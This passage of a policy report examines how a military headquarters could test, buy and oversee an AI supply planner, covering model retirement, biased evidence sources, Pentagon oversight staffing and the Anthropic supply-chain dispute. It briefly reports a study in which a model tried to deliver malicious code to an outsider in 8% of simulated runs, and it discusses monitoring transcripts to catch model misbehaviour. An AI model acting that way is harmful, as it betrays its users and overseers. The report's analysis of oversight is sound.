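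Customers may also not know how the supplier's recommended replacement will behave. Anthropic recommended Opus 4.8 as the replacement for Opus 4.1, which retired in August 2026. In AISI's simulated security challenges, Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 8% of runs. The study did not include Opus 4.1, so customers could not tell from it whether switching made such behaviour more or less likely.

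A supplier can also remove settings that users rely on. In the October 2026 version of its programming interface, Anthropic removed temperature, a setting that adjusts how much a model's answers vary. A headquarters that had used it to make the planner more repeatable would have to test again after moving to that version.

The staff can gain time by testing each likely successor when it comes out instead of waiting for the retirement notice. They should also store the old planner's answers to the standard test for comparison, because they can't run the planner after it is retired. A contract could require the supplier to keep the old version running until the new one has passed. NSPM-11's wording on preventing use arguably supports such a term, although the memorandum does not mention routine retirement. Holding a copy of the model on government computers gives stronger protection, but somebody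 then has to maintain it.

If the old model is retired before the tests are complete, the headquarters can either use an untested planner or go back to planning by hand. The commander should choose well before the retirement date, while officers still have time to practise planning by hand.

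## Who produces the evidence and who checks it

The headquarters cannot repeat every test each time a supplier retires a model, so its commander will rely partly on other people's results. Each of these people sees a different part of the system, and most stand to gain from a particular answer.

### From the developer to the official who signs

| Who | What they can usually see | What may influence their findings |
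|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training and every test the company ran | Good results help sales, though a fault that comes out later can damage the company |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to show | The evaluator may need the developer's permission, or its money, for the next review |
| Government tester | The model and secret information about enemies, but seldom the training data | Political leaders want quick adoption, but testers may take the blame for faults they miss |
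| Buying office | The supplier's offer and the results of its own trial | The office wants the system |
| Official who accepts the risk | A summary | Superiors ask every month how fast projects are moving |

The developer knows far more about its system than anyone else does, including which tests it ran but did not publish. Leaving out some tests can mislead a buyer even if every published figure is true. If an AI planner makes three serious errors per 1,000 orders, three times the commander's limit, it still has about a 22% chance of completing a test of 500 orders without a serious error. If the developer runs five such tests on different orders, the chance that at least one is error-free is about 72%, and the developer can publish only that one. A buyer should therefore ask how many tests the developer ran, as well as what the best result was.

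Outside evaluators have less reason than developers to present a model favourably, but they usually work under conditions the developer sets. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's risk report from a text the company supplied. Outside evaluators also tend to test the model in their own set-up, without the headquarters' data, tools or officers.

Government testers can use secret intelligence about how an enemy might attack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, intends to run security evaluations with other agencies. But NIST officials told GAO, for its April 2026 audit of AI purchases, that well-defined universal tests do not exist yet because AI services vary too much. A pass from a government laboratory would therefore be weak evidence that a system can handle a particular task, such as ordering fuel.

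The office buying an AI system knows the job best but often has the least knowledge of the technology. Officials at all five agencies in the April audit had trouble getting access to specialists such as data scientists. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a team buying AI to help assess benefit claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor. An office in that position may end up using the supplier's measure of success.

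A test result of "no serious errors in 500 peacetime orders, on the supplier's own servers" may be shortened to "passed testing" before it reaches the official who accepts the risk.

### What a classified network hides

Much of the best evidence about frontier models comes from people reading transcripts of what the models did. Anthropic found Mythos Preview's worst behaviour by monitoring how its own staff used the model. When a model moves to a classified network, its developer usually can no longer see how people use it, and most outside evaluators lack the clearance. That leaves cleared government staff to read the transcripts, and few of them have the skills to do it.

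They may also lack the tools. In a survey for a GAO audit published in October 2026, the Marine Corps reported that the Pentagon's responsible-AI tools were not available in its classified environment, and the Air Force complained that it could learn too little about the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models (Bot Mutiny, *Pentagon Responsible AI*, 2026).

Testing in secret lets staff use real war plans and prevents an enemy from studying the results. But it also makes the findings hard to share. If the headquarters discovers that a certain kind of forged report fools its AI planner, the details may be secret. The developer then cannot repair the fault unless it has engineers with security clearance, and a unit using the same model on another network may never hear of it.

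### The Pentagon's responsible-AI staff

"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. According to GAO's October audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, the chief AI office writes the guidance and the services and agencies carry it out. The office's Responsible AI Division was assigned to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, and also to streamline policy barriers. Those aims can conflict, since a rigorous test sometimes shows that a barrier should stay. In August 2025 the department moved the chief AI office, which had reported to the Deputy Secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose job includes promoting new technology. The office's warnings now have to pass through that official.

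By February 2026 the division had filled only three of its ten posts, leaving it few people to give warnings. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The department had by then reported 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each member of the division, and officials thought the true number was higher. The services, however, are supposed to do most of the checking.

The working council that has coordinated responsible AI across the department since 2021 did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had difficulty learning about other services' practices while it built its own oversight system. The council has resumed meeting, but it still has no charter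 setting out its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained unfinished.

GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one AI use each, in the summer of 2025. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the results:

| Question about the chosen use | Answers from ten respondents |
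|---|---|
| Do any of its requirements match the department's responsible-AI principles? | Four said none did |
| Will anyone monitor its output continuously after fielding? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |

The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents. An office that has identified no operational risks probably has not looked very hard. GAO cautions that ten cases cannot represent all 378, and the respondents were describing their own programmes, so their answers may be too favourable. Nine of the ten had at least begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, but that does not show that the bodies are monitoring anything.

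The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing. It will need to act fairly soon, because the same chief AI officer leads the team that Section 1533 requires to assess AI models.

### Cuts to operational testing

The Pentagon's operational test office has much stronger formal independence. Congress created it in 1983, after failures such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, and its director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), 106 of the 126 posts were filled. Hegseth wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected the cuts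 to save $300 million a year.

Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes his broader reasoning from a speech that November: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This position is coherent, since troops can die waiting for a weapon. But the department can make that trade sensibly only if someone measures the extra risk, and that is the test office's job.

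GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office had recovered to 45 civilian posts by January 2026, while Military Times dates the recovery to September 2025. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. That works out to about two programmes per authorised civilian post before the cut and nearly four afterwards. This is a rough measure of workload, because the posts include administrators and exclude military staff.

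Of the 92 weapons programmes removed from the list, some had finished testing, some had merged and others had ended. The office itself decided that the rest no longer needed oversight. Lawmakers have asked how far the staff shortage influenced those decisions.

The most important gaps for AI are in expertise and in oversight of faster purchasing routes. The reorganisation abolished a directorate whose work included emerging technologies, though the cyber team was back to nine of its ten posts by January. Stopping a support contract cut staff off from test data for about two months. By February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which lets the armed services prototype and field equipment quickly. Its staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests.

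Those staff told GAO that the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They have an interest in a larger office, but they are also best placed to know. Military Times notes that GAO reported a risk and did not confirm any case of a fielded system with an undetected problem. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a smaller test office is also less likely to find one.

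Outsiders can check less than before. Senator Warren's office (2026) complained in an August letter to Hegseth that all the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. POGO, a watchdog group, has archived copies. The headquarters' staff could have learned from those reports how other systems failed, even though their planner is not a weapon and would probably never have been on the oversight list.

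### What buyers have learned

The Pentagon's Maven targeting programme shows how rushing at the start can weaken a buyer's position. Officials told GAO for the April audit that the department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get new abilities quickly. They then found they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries they needed. Later they gave several vendors small contracts to try out their products before making larger purchases, and added performance requirements to follow-on contracts.

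The disaster agency FEMA had a similar problem. It bought a generative AI tool through an existing contract to meet a deadline, and under that contract it could not require the vendor to carry out tests after the purchase. Another FEMA team found that a damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, but did not record this for colleagues who might use the same contract. GAO examined only 13 purchases, so these cases do not show how often such problems occur.

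Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, give much the same advice, based on a wider survey of governments. They recommend that, before asking for bids, buyers write testable requirements that can be put in a contract, and that buyers keep their own ability to check suppliers' claims. They also want governments to publish acceptable error rates and testing protocols so that suppliers can design for them from the start. For the planner, this would mean publishing the limit of one serious error per 1,000 orders, along with a definition of "serious".

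Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how governments apply their responsible-AI commitments when they buy AI systems, so their advice rests more on argument than on results. Their study also leaves out logistics, including the supply planner's work, but the advice does not depend on the system being a weapon.

Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) has gone further in naming who is responsible. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes a network of senior officers in 17 organisations, from the Army to the nuclear weapons manufacturer AWE. Each officer states yearly whether the organisation follows the ministry's AI policy, and backs the statement with evidence that others can audit. But these officers do not develop, test or certify systems, so their statements depend on testing by others.

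The ministry calls its progress "formative", and the officers all named a shortage of qualified staff as the biggest difficulty. They also reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms. This is unusually frank for an official self-assessment, but the organisations were still assessing their own work, and the published report has no figures on how many systems failed a test or how many uses were refused approval.

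### Who sets the limits on use

A developer may also want to limit how its customers use a model. Anthropic's terms for national security customers prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept a similar term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. A unit that had tested a planner built on Claude would have had to start again with another model.

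The argument for the Pentagon is that law and elected government should set the limits on military force, and that a company should not be able to add limits of its own. A commander cannot easily plan an operation around a supplier's interpretation of "autonomous warfare". The government also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The appeals court accepted this, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

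Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's arguments that the court has given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* adds the company's warning that businesses could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

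Another argument for supplier limits rests on evidence, because the developer knows the model's faults best and may reasonably refuse a use for which it considers the model too unreliable. Limits in a contract also can't be changed without the supplier's agreement, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without anyone else's consent.

In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the department had "ample support" for excluding Claude under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The rulings concern different laws, so both could stand, although Anthropic says they conflict. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive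 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision appears to have followed, so the September ruling stands.

The Pentagon is right that a supplier's power over a model is a real risk to operations, but every developer that hosts or updates its own model has that power. This is a reason to single out Anthropic only if its refusal makes it more likely to use that power. For someone deciding whether to field a system, "any lawful use" also leaves open the harder question of whether the model does a lawful task well. If suppliers conclude that objecting to a use will hurt their business, they may also become less open about the weaknesses that made them object.

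### Access, shared ranges and unseen tests

Buyers have the most influence before they sign, so the contract should settle who can see what. The planner's contract could require the developer to list every relevant test it ran, including the failures, and to report any serious fault it finds later. It could also give the headquarters complete records of what the planner does, let an independent tester examine it, and allow the staff to share results with other units. If the planner runs on a classified network, the contract would need to provide for security-cleared engineers at the developer. Some suppliers will refuse these terms or charge more, and it is useful to know that before relying on them.

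Few headquarters could build a realistic test environment, since even AISI needed five months for its hardest cyber range. Units could share one, perhaps the AI test range that officials were told to plan in NSPM-11. It could include jammed radio links, forged reports and a copy of the ordering software. Sharing a range would make results from different suppliers easier to compare. However, any mistake in it would mislead every unit, and suppliers would gradually learn to tailor their systems to its tests, so its operators would have to keep changing the scenarios.

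The White House budget office's guidance on buying AI, M-25-22, recommends test data that the vendor cannot see and that closely resembles real operating data. The guidance does not cover national security systems, but the headquarters could follow it anyway. Suppose a supplier claims one serious error per 1,000 orders, and the staff try the planner on 300 orders that nobody outside the headquarters has seen. If they reject the claim after two or more serious errors, they will wrongly reject a true claim about 4% of the time. If the real rate is one in 100, they will reject the claim about 80% of the time. The test is far too small to justify approving the planner, but it can catch an exaggerated claim with little effort.

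The orders stay secret only if the staff run the test on computers the supplier cannot see into. If the staff send the orders to the supplier's servers, they should assume they can use those orders only once. Whoever runs the test should also write a page for the official who accepts the risk. The programme's manager should be able to comment on that page but not change it.
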